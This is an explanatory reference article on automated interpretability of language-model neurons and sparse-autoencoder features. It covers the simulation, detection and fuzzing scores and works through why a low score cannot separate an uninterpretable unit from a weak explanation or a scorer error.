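# Whether a low explanation score means an uninterpretable unit or a weak explanation

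## Units, explanations and how explanations are scored

Automated interpretability methods use one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the parts of another neural network respond to. Each part gets a short phrase, such as "days of the week", and a score for how well a reader who knows only the phrase can predict where in a text that part is active. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) set out the procedure that much later work follows or modifies. The paper applied it to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that was already old and small at the time.

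### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a long vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most of its successors, each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector alone. The MLP consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the incoming vector $x$ and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function $g$:

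$$a = g(w \cdot x + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The result $a$ is the neuron's activation at that token, and the neuron "fires" where $a$ is high. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

Researchers describe these neurons one at a time largely because nobody can write a sentence that predicts 6,400 numbers at once, whereas anyone can check a sentence about one number against the recorded values. When it announced the work, OpenAI described the study of individual components as a simple first step, with whole circuits of interacting neurons as the eventual target. Until then, people had examined neurons by hand, which is slow even for GPT-2 and infeasible for a network with hundreds of billions of parameters.

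The approach works best if each neuron stands for one thing, and many do not. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier research found most neurons to be polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated concepts. A popular hypothesis is that a model stores its concepts as directions in activation space, each spread over many neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many concepts.

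Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover those directions. An SAE is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activity of one layer of the model. It rewrites the layer's vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. In a basic version,

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad x \approx d_0 + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where the encoder weights $e_i$ and $c_i$ determine how strongly direction $d_i$ is present. Training pushes the sum to reproduce $x$ accurately while keeping nearly all the $f_i$ at zero. For Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, Paulo and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 or 131,000 directions per layer, of which on average some 30 to 70 were nonzero at any token. Each $f_i$ is an SAE feature. Like a neuron, it yields one number per token, so the same methods of description apply to it, and the word "unit" covers both.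 The hope is that features are closer than neurons to being monosemantic, meaning that each responds to a single concept. In the tests of Paulo and colleagues the explanations of features did score clearly higher than those of neurons.

### The explain-and-score pipeline

The OpenAI procedure studies a subject model, here GPT-2 XL, using an explainer and a scorer. The explainer writes a description of a unit, and the scorer (which Bills and colleagues call the simulator) predicts the unit's activity from that description. GPT-4 served as both.

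For example, GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, drew this neuron from the best-scoring ones in OpenAI's published data.

The OpenAI team ran excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded the neuron's activation at every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the team used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and kept the five with the highest single activation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) instead give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20 in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. For the example neuron, the top excerpts would presumably be ones in which the name of a weekday strongly activated it.

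The team then gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation, along with a few worked examples for other neurons, and asked it to state briefly what the neuron responds to. InfoQ (2023) gives an example: "the main thing this neuron does is find phrases related to community". The team chose strongly activating excerpts because GPT-4 wrote better explanations from them than from random text.

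GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some new excerpts, without the neuron's real activations, and predicted an activation for every token. Given the explanation "days of the week" and the sentence "I have a music class every Wednesday evening", a competent scorer predicts a high activation for "Wednesday" and activations near zero for the other tokens. Huang and colleagues ran that sentence through GPT-2 XL, and the neuron fired on it, as the explanation predicts.

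The explanation score, also called the simulation score, is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$ in the scoring set, the text set aside for this test:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and a value of 0 means that they have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction leaves $r$ unchanged, so the scorer has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

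Suppose, with invented numbers, that each word of the "Wednesday" sentence is a token. The scorer predicts 10 for "Wednesday" and 0 elsewhere, while the neuron's actual activations are 8 on "Wednesday", 2 on "evening" and 0 elsewhere. Then $r$ is 0.97. If we add the six words "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery", and the scorer predicts 10 for "Thursday" but the neuron does not fire on any of them, the correlation over both fragments falls to 0.64. Huang and colleagues did find that the neuron failed to fire in that sentence, even though its explanation had scored at least 0.8.

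How often such misses count towards the score depends on the scoring set. OpenAI's standard set, as Huang and colleagues describe it, had ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five sampled at random. The mixture was a compromise, since neurons fire rarely and a small random sample may contain almost no activity to predict. A short explanation also cannot cover everything a polysemantic neuron does, but the top excerpts at least test whether it covers the strongest behaviour.

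Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding measure, which Atkinson and Feucht call the paper's gold standard. Ablation scoring replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs, and records how far the model's predictions of the next token move. The score is

$$1 - \frac{D(\text{simulated})}{D(\text{mean})}$$

where $D$ is the average divergence from the model's normal output, and "mean" stands for a control run in which the neuron's average activation replaces every real one. A perfect simulation scores 1, and a simulation no better than the constant average scores 0. Because the measure is expensive, the team relied mostly on the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable stand-in.

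Both measures test an explanation of what makes a neuron fire, not how it then affects the rest of the network. OpenAI acknowledged this limit, giving the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

### Detection and fuzzing scores

Simulation requires predicting a number at every token, which is slow and takes a lot of compute, and SAEs can have millions of features. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source research group, proposed two scores that need less compute, which Paulo and colleagues developed in their paper. Both treat the explanation as a classifier that should separate text on which the unit is active from text on which it is not. The reasoning is that an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so whether it fires is most of what there is to predict.

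In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a few short passages, then marks each passage 1 if it contains what the explanation describes and 0 if it does not. The scorer does not have to identify which token activates the unit. In a sample prompt from Paulo and colleagues, the explanation concerns American football positions, and the correct answer is 1 for the passages about a tight end or a tackle and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

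Fuzzing tests an explanation at the level of tokens. The scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In some passages the marked tokens are the ones that activated the unit, and in others they are not. Implementations differ in how they choose these incorrect tokens. EleutherAI's original version marked inactive tokens in passages that activate the unit. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations and their scores, describes a version that marks random tokens in passages that do not activate the unit.

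The result of either test is an accuracy, and plain accuracy misleads when one class is larger. EleutherAI's initial design had 50 positive and 20 negative examples per feature. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 50 of 70, or 71 per cent, with no help from the explanation. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on the two classes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{positives it accepts}}{\text{all positives}} + \frac{\text{negatives it rejects}}{\text{all negatives}}\right)$$

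Under balanced accuracy, a scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.5, and one that guesses gets 0.5 on average. Paulo and colleagues used 100 examples of each kind, so plain and balanced accuracy are equal in their case. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses simulation, detection and fuzzing, but reports detection and fuzzing scores as an AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is also 0.5 for AUC.

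A detection or fuzzing score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a simulation score of 0, and a 0.6 means different things on the two scales. Paulo and colleagues measured the baseline for detection and fuzzing by giving the scorer explanations that belonged to other features. The median was 0.51 on both tests, and the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.45 to 0.57. Real explanations of SAE features had medians of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Since a quarter of the mismatched explanations scored 0.57 or more on fuzzing, a fuzzing score just under 0.6 for a single feature is hard to distinguish from the score of an irrelevant explanation.

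The scores also measure somewhat different things. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One explanation described its feature as responding to web addresses that contain query parameters. It had a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19. The scorer can accept a marked web address and reject marked words elsewhere just from the information that the feature concerns web addresses. Simulation requires it to identify the part of the address on which the feature fires, which the explanation doesn't specify.

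### The result for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in May 2023. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that, according to GPT-4, they account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. A correlation of 0.8 means that a straight-line fit to the simulated activations captures 64 per cent of the variance in the real ones. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700 neurons at or above 0.8, or 0.6 per cent. By either count, more than 99 per cent of neurons fell short, and OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of its explanations scored poorly.

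Typical scores were far below the threshold. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10 on the mixture of top and random excerpts. Lee and colleagues got an average of 0.12 for explanations that GPT-4 wrote from OpenAI's original prompt. They sampled neurons evenly from all 48 layers and used the weaker GPT-3.5 as scorer. OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, and said it had found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well.

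The OpenAI team had asked for short descriptions, and it noted that better explanations might not fix every low score because some neurons may behave in ways that no short description can capture. Such a neuron could be highly polysemantic or could represent a single concept "that humans don't understand or have words for". But OpenAI also reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of human writers and that revising them raised their scores, so at least some of the shortfall came from the explainer. Lee and colleagues likewise attributed the low scores partly to neurons that have no simple function and partly to the method's failure to find functions that do exist, but they did not estimate how much each contributed.

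A neuron may score 0.1 because it has no pattern that a short phrase could state. The score may also be low because GPT-4 missed a clear pattern, because the scorer misapplied a sound explanation, or because ten excerpts were too few to test one. The published scores are not enough to determine which cause applies to a given neuron, or how common each is among the hundreds of thousands that scored poorly.

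## Why one score cannot separate the unit from its explanation

The scorer tested a sentence about the neuron, though a score of 0.1 is easy to misread as a fact about the neuron itself.

### Explanation quality and interpretability

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines an evaluation as a function of a unit, a dataset and an explanation, and shows that 19 existing methods fit this form. Its example is a unit in an image model that fires on pets. The dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat. One score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of pictures where the unit fires and the explanation applies by the number where at least one of these is true. For this same unit, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

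Each of those numbers measures the quality of an explanation, and it belongs to a pair of unit and explanation. To get a number that belongs to the unit, we have to ask how well the best possible explanation would do. Let $Q(u,E)$ be the score that explanation $E$ of unit $u$ would get from an ideal scorer, which applies the explanation correctly to every text and uses no other information. The attainable score is the highest value of $Q$ over the set $L$ of permitted explanations:

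$$A(u) = \max_{E \in L} Q(u, E)$$

For the pet unit, $A$ is 1 if $L$ contains the word "pet" and 0.67 if $L$ contains only the names of single species. $A$ also depends on the measure. Under recall, the share of the unit's firings that the explanation covers, "animal" also scores 1, and "anything at all" would score 1 for every unit. An attainable score is informative only under a measure that penalises explanations for being too broad as well as too narrow, as IoU and correlation do.

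When we call a unit interpretable, we are making a claim about its best possible explanation. That claim is incomplete until we specify the explanation's language, its maximum length, the data and the audience.

Work on image models, where researchers often use logical formulas as explanations instead of English, shows why explanations need a length limit. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, study formulas such as "(cat OR car) AND white", built from concepts that annotators have marked in a set of pictures. The score is the IoU between the regions where the unit is most active and the regions that the formula picks out. They point out that with no limit on length, the highest possible score would approach 1, so every unit would count as explained. Likewise, an English list of every passage on which a neuron fired would predict those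 passages perfectly but wouldn't help anyone understand the neuron. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes an explanation of a network good, identifies accuracy and simplicity as the main criteria researchers use to judge explanations built from SAEs. Researchers usually limit formulas to about three concepts, and English explanations of neurons and features to a phrase or a sentence.

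Two explanations with different meanings can get the same score if the dataset lacks the pictures that would distinguish them. For one unit, La Rosa and Gilpin compare "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" with "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Only the second formula includes a ball pit in a dining room, but the dataset has no such picture, so the two score the same. The score therefore supports either formula only for the kinds of pictures in the dataset.

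Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call an SAE feature interpretable if a person can intuitively understand its meaning and so tell text that activates it from text that does not. They question the assumption that this meaning must fit into a few words. If they are right, a feature could be interpretable even if its best possible English explanation scores low, because someone might recognise the pattern without being able to phrase it. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, count a feature as interpretable even if it is polysemantic, responding to several unrelated topics, as long as its description covers them all.

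### Splitting the shortfall

The distance between an observed score $S$ and a perfect score of 1 divides into three parts:

$$1 - S = \underbrace{(1 - A)}_{\text{limit of the unit}} + \underbrace{(A - Q)}_{\text{explanation gap}} + \underbrace{(Q - S)}_{\text{scorer error}}$$

The split, like the notion of an attainable score, is this reference's own analysis. It holds by arithmetic, since $A$ and $Q$ cancel, and it separates three different problems. If $1 - A$ is large, no permitted explanation predicts the unit well. If the explanation gap is large, a better explanation exists than the one written. Scorer error is the difference between the score the explanation deserved and the score it received. It includes chance variation in the scoring set as well as mistakes by the scoring model, because $A$ and $Q$ refer to the whole distribution of text and $S$ to a few excerpts from it.

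Scorer error can be negative, unlike the limit of the unit and the explanation gap. The observed score exceeds the deserved one whenever the scorer's predictions match the unit for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that the way researchers construct test examples leaves clues to the right answers. A simple rule that used those clues and never read the explanation did better than the recorded language-model scorers on every stored fuzzing dataset in the study. Language models may also use such clues. The one scorer that the paper could test got higher scores on data that contained them, although the paper did not show that the clues changed the ranking of features.

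A negative scorer error, which inflates the score, can hide a weak explanation. Suppose a unit's best explanation would score 0.8 and its current one should score 0.5. If the scorer gains 0.2 from clues, the current explanation scores 0.7, close to the best attainable score.

$S$ is one measured number that depends on three unknowns, so measuring it more precisely cannot determine them. Changing one component at a time does show that all three matter. OpenAI found that average scores rose with the capability of the explainer. The neurons and the test stayed the same, so the improvement came from a smaller explanation gap. OpenAI also got higher scores by training subject models with different activation functions (the $g$ in a neuron's formula). That produces different neurons, which may have higher attainable scores or may be easier for an explainer to describe well. On the scoring side,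 *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* notes that smaller scorer models give lower detection and fuzzing scores.

### Three units that score 0.71

An invented example makes the ambiguity exact. Take three units, each with one explanation, and use correlation as the score.

The two-concept unit fires with equal strength on the days of the week and on the names of chess openings. Each concept accounts for one token in a thousand, and they never overlap. The explanation is "days of the week", and an ideal scorer applies it. If $p$ is the frequency of each concept, the correlation between prediction and activity is

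$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1 - 2p}{2(1 - p)}}$$

which is 0.71 for $p = 0.001$ and approaches $1/\sqrt{2}$ as the concepts become rarer.

The noisy unit has an activation of $c + n$. The explanation describes the signal $c$ perfectly, while $n$ is variation unrelated to $c$ and just as large in variance. The ideal scorer predicts $c$, and the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(c) \cdot 2\,\mathrm{Var}(c)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

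"Noise" here means variation in the activations that no permitted explanation predicts. It is not random, since a network gives the same activation every time it processes the same text. A much longer description might capture some of it.

The third unit is clean, with an activation of exactly $c$, and its explanation describes $c$ perfectly. However, the scorer is unreliable and predicts $c + n$, where the error $n$ has the same variance as $c$. Correlation is symmetric, so the calculation is the same as for the noisy unit with activation and prediction swapped, and the score is again 0.71.

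| Unit | Limit of the unit | Explanation gap | Scorer error | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts, one named | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | Naming the other concept |
| Noise as variable as the signal | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | A different unit, or a longer permitted description |
| Clean unit, unreliable scorer | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | A better scorer |

Adding "and chess openings" to the explanation raises the two-concept unit's score to 1. Neither rewording the explanation within the length limit nor improving the scorer helps the noisy unit. A researcher would have to change the unit itself, for instance by training a new SAE on the same layer. For the clean unit, averaging the predictions of four scorers would raise the score to 0.89 if their errors are independent. Only one of these repairs would help any given unit, and someone who sees only three scores of 0.71 has no basis for choosing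 among them.

Even knowing that the explanation is at fault does not settle how to fix it. When a unit is either on or off and is rarely on, its correlation with an on-or-off prediction is close to

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

where precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. The explanation of the two-concept unit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues create the same situation deliberately when they test scoring measures by deleting half of a concept's labels, and they class it as an explanation that is too specific. An explanation with the opposite fault can score the same. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that half of all occurrences of "stop" follow one of those two words, and that the two are equally common. The explanation "the word stop" then has a recall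 of 1 and a precision of 0.5. "The word stop after don't" has the reverse. Both score 0.71, and one needs narrowing while the other needs widening.

Real units can have several of these problems at once, and their effects on the score interact. If the two-concept unit has both its incomplete explanation and the unreliable scorer, its score drops to 0.50. The explanation gap is still 0.29, but scorer error is now 0.21 instead of 0.29, because the same noise lowers the score less when the explanation is worse. Fixing only the explanation would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.71, a gain of 0.21 rather than 0.29, because the explanation gap measures what a better explanation would gain with an ideal scorer. A team that rewrites its explanations and sees a smaller gain than it hoped for may therefore have improved them more than the scores suggest.

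### The asymmetry between high and low scores

A high score, unlike a low one, shows that the unit can be explained well, provided the scorer is not inflating the result. In that case, $Q$ is at least as high as $S$, and $A$ is at least as high as $Q$. For example, if the explanation "days of the week" has a valid score of 0.9, the neuron's attainable score is at least 0.9. Anyone who doubts this can test the explanation on new text.

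A low score does not put a comparable upper bound on $A$. A unit is uninterpretable if every permitted explanation fails, but a low score shows only that one explanation failed.

This argument depends on the word "valid". Huang and colleagues tested explanations that the OpenAI method had scored at 0.8 or above. They read each one as a claim that the neuron fires on all and only the text that refers to the concept, and found high error rates. On that reading, the scores had overstated the quality of the explanations. Even perfectly accurate scores have a second limit. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature with the explanation "plural nouns" in a collection where 100 other features have the same label. A score of 0.95 means that the phrase predicts when this feature fires, but it may predict the others equally well, so it doesn't distinguish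 this feature from them. This doesn't affect the attainable score, since $A$ measures only prediction, but it does limit what a reader should take "explained" to mean.

We can prove that no good explanation exists when the language is small enough to search. La Rosa and Gilpin wrote an algorithm that calculates an upper bound on the score that any extension of a partial formula could reach. It discards the partial formula if that bound falls below a score that another formula is guaranteed to reach, so it finds the best formula without trying them all. With 1,198 overlapping concepts, the search took about 96 minutes per unit on average. The usual method, beam search, extends only the few most promising partial formulas at each step. It missed the best-scoring formula, or found one with the same score but a different structure, for 9, 23 and 39 per cent of units in three image networks.

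Because this algorithm finds the attainable score, we can calculate the split. Among the units in one ResNet where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU was 0.073 for beam search and 0.077 for the optimum. Beam search therefore fell 0.927 short of a perfect score of 1, with 0.004 due to the explanation gap and 0.923 due to the limit of the unit. Scorer error contributes little because the annotations determine where each concept is present. In this setting, a low score comes almost entirely from the unit and the language, so better searching would change little.

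The result does not carry over directly to language models. The explanations can use only 1,198 labels and a few ways of joining them, so the low maximum score may reflect the limited labels as much as any disorder in the units. Explanations in free English could express more, which might raise the maximum score, but the best one would be far harder to find, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find it.

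When researchers apply a cut-off, a tiny difference in score can change whether a unit counts as interpretable. La Rosa and Gilpin follow earlier work in calling a unit "not interpretable" if its IoU is below 0.04. Beam search explained one unit as "(table OR sink) AND white", which scores 0.036. The optimal formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", groups the same concepts differently and scores 0.040, which brings the unit up to the threshold.

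### The inference from a low score to an uninterpretable unit

Paulo and Belrose write that scoring by explanation makes it hard to separate the interpretability of the features from the writing and testing of the explanations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *DECODE* that a low score "conflates SAE-driven failures with explainer-driven failures". Puri and colleagues attribute the wide spread of their scores both to features that are inherently hard to interpret and to poor descriptions.

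Other papers still treat the score as a measurement of the unit. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), which proposes a new kind of SAE, uses the accuracy of a language-model judge "to objectively quantify" how monosemantic each feature is. La Rosa and Gilpin themselves suggest a shortcut that relies on inferring from a low score that a unit is uninterpretable. Their exact search is slowest for units that align with no concept, so they propose running beam search first and refining only the units that appear interpretable from its results. If beam search missed a unit's good explanation, they would never run the exact search that could find it.

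Written out, the argument from a low score to an uninterpretable unit needs four premises:

1. The scorer would have given a good explanation a high score.
2. The explainer would have found a good explanation if the permitted language contained one.
3. The permitted language and length could express any pattern that people would understand.
4. The examples show the unit's full behaviour.

Together with a low score, these premises imply that the unit has no pattern that people would understand. Each premise adds one step, so someone who accepts only some of them can draw only part of the conclusion. If the scorer is reliable, a low $S$ means a low $Q$, so this explanation is poor. If the explainer is reliable, a low $Q$ means a low $A$, so no permitted explanation is good. Under the assumption about language, a low $A$ means that the data contain no understandable pattern. The assumption about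 data extends that conclusion from the examples to the unit.

All four can fail. In the data of Paulo and colleagues, one explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. It was specific about the kinds of tokens that activate the feature but vague about the context in which they activate it. A researcher who had run only the detection test would have judged the explanation worthless. The explainer can also fail on patterns that are simple to state. Puri and colleagues show a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". The explainer could have given the full expression within any reasonable length limit.

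The premise about data fails when the sample lacks the text that the feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to Welsh, but the sample contains no Welsh. The recorded activity would be stray weak activations on English, and a competent explainer would correctly report that they have nothing in common. The low score would be accurate for the sample, but it would wrongly suggest that the feature is uninterpretable.

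The premise about language is harder to check, because rejecting it can excuse any result. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that produced more high-scoring features than its competitors, but also more low-scoring ones. The paper describes the low-scoring features as "non-literal", with a meaning that its scoring method cannot recover from input or output tokens, and counts them as evidence that the method extracts more from the model. That could be right, but features that mean nothing would also score low, so a low score is not evidence for or against hidden meaning. The claim needs support from a separate test that can detect the supposed meaning.

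A low score can still be good evidence that a unit has no good short description. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the explainer finds a good description when one exists, and on how common units with good descriptions are. Suppose 500 of 1,000 units have a good short description and the scorer makes no mistakes. If the explainer misses 10 per cent of the good descriptions, 550 units score low, and 500 of them (91 per cent) really have no such description. If it misses half, the figure falls to 67 per cent. If it misses half and only 200 of the 1,000 units lack a good description, 600 units score low, and two thirds of them do have one.

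There is some evidence that the favourable case occurs. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers diagnose the 16,384 features of one SAE, trained on a layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each researcher judged around a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. Of the features whose explanations counted as inadequate, 84 to 90 per cent were classed as firing on mixed examples with no coherent pattern. The others had a pattern that the explainers had missed. The share with no coherent pattern was lower in the judgements made by hand, at 69 to 81 per cent.

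On those figures, when a feature of that SAE is poorly explained, the feature is more likely to be at fault than the explanation, but the labels behind the figures are uncertain. The three researchers' pooled labels agreed only moderately with a later, slower labelling by one author of the paper, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The scheme also had no separate category for polysemantic features, so a feature like the two-concept unit above could have been labelled incoherent when it needed only a longer description. Units with more than two concepts would be even easier to mistake for noise. The case for blaming the unit is weaker still for GPT-2 XL neurons, because GPT-4 explained them less well than people did.

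## Whether polysemantic units are uninterpretable or described too briefly

Polysemantic units are the hardest case for the premise about language and length. Each concept such a unit responds to may be easy to name, but the full list may be too long for the phrase or sentence that researchers usually allow. We could conclude either that the unit has no good explanation or that the explainer lacked the room to write one.

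### The score for naming one concept out of several

Suppose a unit fires with equal strength on $k$ concepts that never overlap, and each concept accounts for a fraction $p$ of all tokens. The explanation correctly names one of them, and an ideal scorer applies it. The prediction is then 1 on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the activity is 1 on a fraction $kp$, and both are 1 only where the named concept occurs. Their covariance is therefore $p - p \cdot kp$, or $p(1-kp)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the simulation score:

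$$r = \frac{p(1-kp)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{kp(1-kp)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-kp}{k(1-p)}}$$

When the concepts are rare, this is close to $1/\sqrt{k}$. In a detection test whose positive examples are split evenly among the $k$ concepts, the scorer accepts $1/k$ of the positives and rejects every negative, so the balanced accuracy is $(1 + 1/k)/2$.

| Concepts ($k$) | Simulation score | Balanced accuracy |
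|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The unit that fires on weekdays and chess openings has $k = 2$. If a unit has ten concepts, a label that correctly names one of them gets a balanced accuracy of only 0.55. In Paulo and colleagues' control test, a quarter of the explanations for other features scored above 0.55 on fuzzing.

An explanation that names $m$ of the $k$ concepts scores about $\sqrt{m/k}$. With ten concepts, the score is 0.32 if the explanation names one, 0.45 if it names two, and 0.55 if it names three, and it reaches 1 only if it names all ten. If the concepts differ in frequency, the score is about the square root of the share of firings that the named concepts cover.

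Omitted concepts are unlikely to fully explain a typical GPT-2 XL neuron's score, although some neurons may respond to dozens of concepts. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. For a correct label of one concept to score that low, the neuron would have to respond to about 46 equally frequent concepts. This estimate is rough because it assumes that neurons are either on or off and that the excerpts are ordinary text, whereas OpenAI chose half its excerpts for strong activation. That choice should favour the named concept, which would make the required number even higher.

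### Scoring sets that hide the other concepts

A polysemantic unit can also get a misleadingly high score. Suppose a unit responds to five equally frequent concepts, and weekdays activate it slightly more than the other four. Every top excerpt will contain a weekday, so an explainer that reads only top excerpts has no evidence of the other four.

The scoring set can have the same bias. A set might contain ten excerpts of 64 tokens each, five of them chosen for their top activation. Those five supply at least five weekday firings. If each of the other concepts occurs once in 2,500 tokens, the set's 640 tokens contain about one firing unrelated to weekdays. The explanation "days of the week" then covers five of the six firings and scores about 0.91, but it would score about 0.45 on ordinary text. Under the split given earlier, scorer error is −0.46, all of it from the choice of examples.

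Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a real unit's apparent meaning can change with the choice of text. BERT is a language model from Google, and the units were the 768 entries of the vector that its final layer assigns to a whole sentence. The team ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through the model and read the ten that activated each unit most in each corpus. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and opened with a date. Those from novels described people pulling documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket.

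To find out how common this was, annotators examined 25 units, 33 random directions in the same space and 29 random sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set was top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the units' top-activating sets and 14 per cent of the random sets. Across the four corpora, the units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns. A researcher using one corpus would therefore usually have found a clear meaning for a unit, but often not the meaning they would have found in another corpus.

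Finding three patterns for unit 221 does not by itself show that the unit is polysemantic, because random directions gave a pattern 82 per cent of the time, as often as the units did. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's space, in which similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction represents anything. A list of the three patterns might therefore describe the sentences at the edges of three corpora and predict little about a fourth.

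Some meanings were consistent across corpora. For each unit and each common word, the team checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose. In a single corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of these unit-word pairs passed, against 1.7 per cent by chance. Only 1.9 per cent passed in all four corpora, but that is still far more than would do so by chance.

A mixed corpus is the obvious precaution. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses prompts from at least two parts of a varied collection of text to examine neurons that promote one particular next token. It argues that such neurons are less prone to the illusion, but concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

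### Methods that write several descriptions

If one label is too few to describe a unit, an explanation method can write several. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. PRISM first samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations, spread evenly over that range so that the very strongest do not dominate the sample. It then converts each excerpt to a vector with a separate text-embedding model and groups the vectors into five clusters. Finally, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the active tokens marked, and writes one label per cluster.

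Two scores go with the labels. The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the five labels, so a low value indicates a polysemantic unit. The description score tests each label separately. Gemini writes ten texts that contain the labelled concept, and the score is the AUC, here the probability that the unit is more active on one of these than on a random control text. Kopf and colleagues tested about 60 units in each of four models:

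| Units | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average label | Earlier method, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The earlier method is OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric for the other models. Output-Centric is a 2025 method that also uses a unit's effect on the model's output.

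PRISM's 0.85 is the best score from five labels, while OpenAI's 0.64 comes from a single label, so the gap overstates the improvement. When the team gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the average label scored 0.52, close to chance, but the best of five scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's one real label. Labels written from clusters of random sentences gave similar results, 0.54 on average and 0.68 for the best. PRISM's best label still scores 0.20 above the fair baseline of 0.65, which is good evidence that at least one of the five usually describes text that activates the neuron. Since the average PRISM label did no better than OpenAI's, there isn't good evidence that the other four do too.

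None of these figures measures whether the list is complete. For a unit with ten concepts, a single correct label could get an AUC of 1, because the test never includes the nine that are missing. The list also probably doesn't cover activations far down the range. When the team drew its excerpts from the weakest quarter, the best label scored 0.69, barely above the best of five irrelevant ones.

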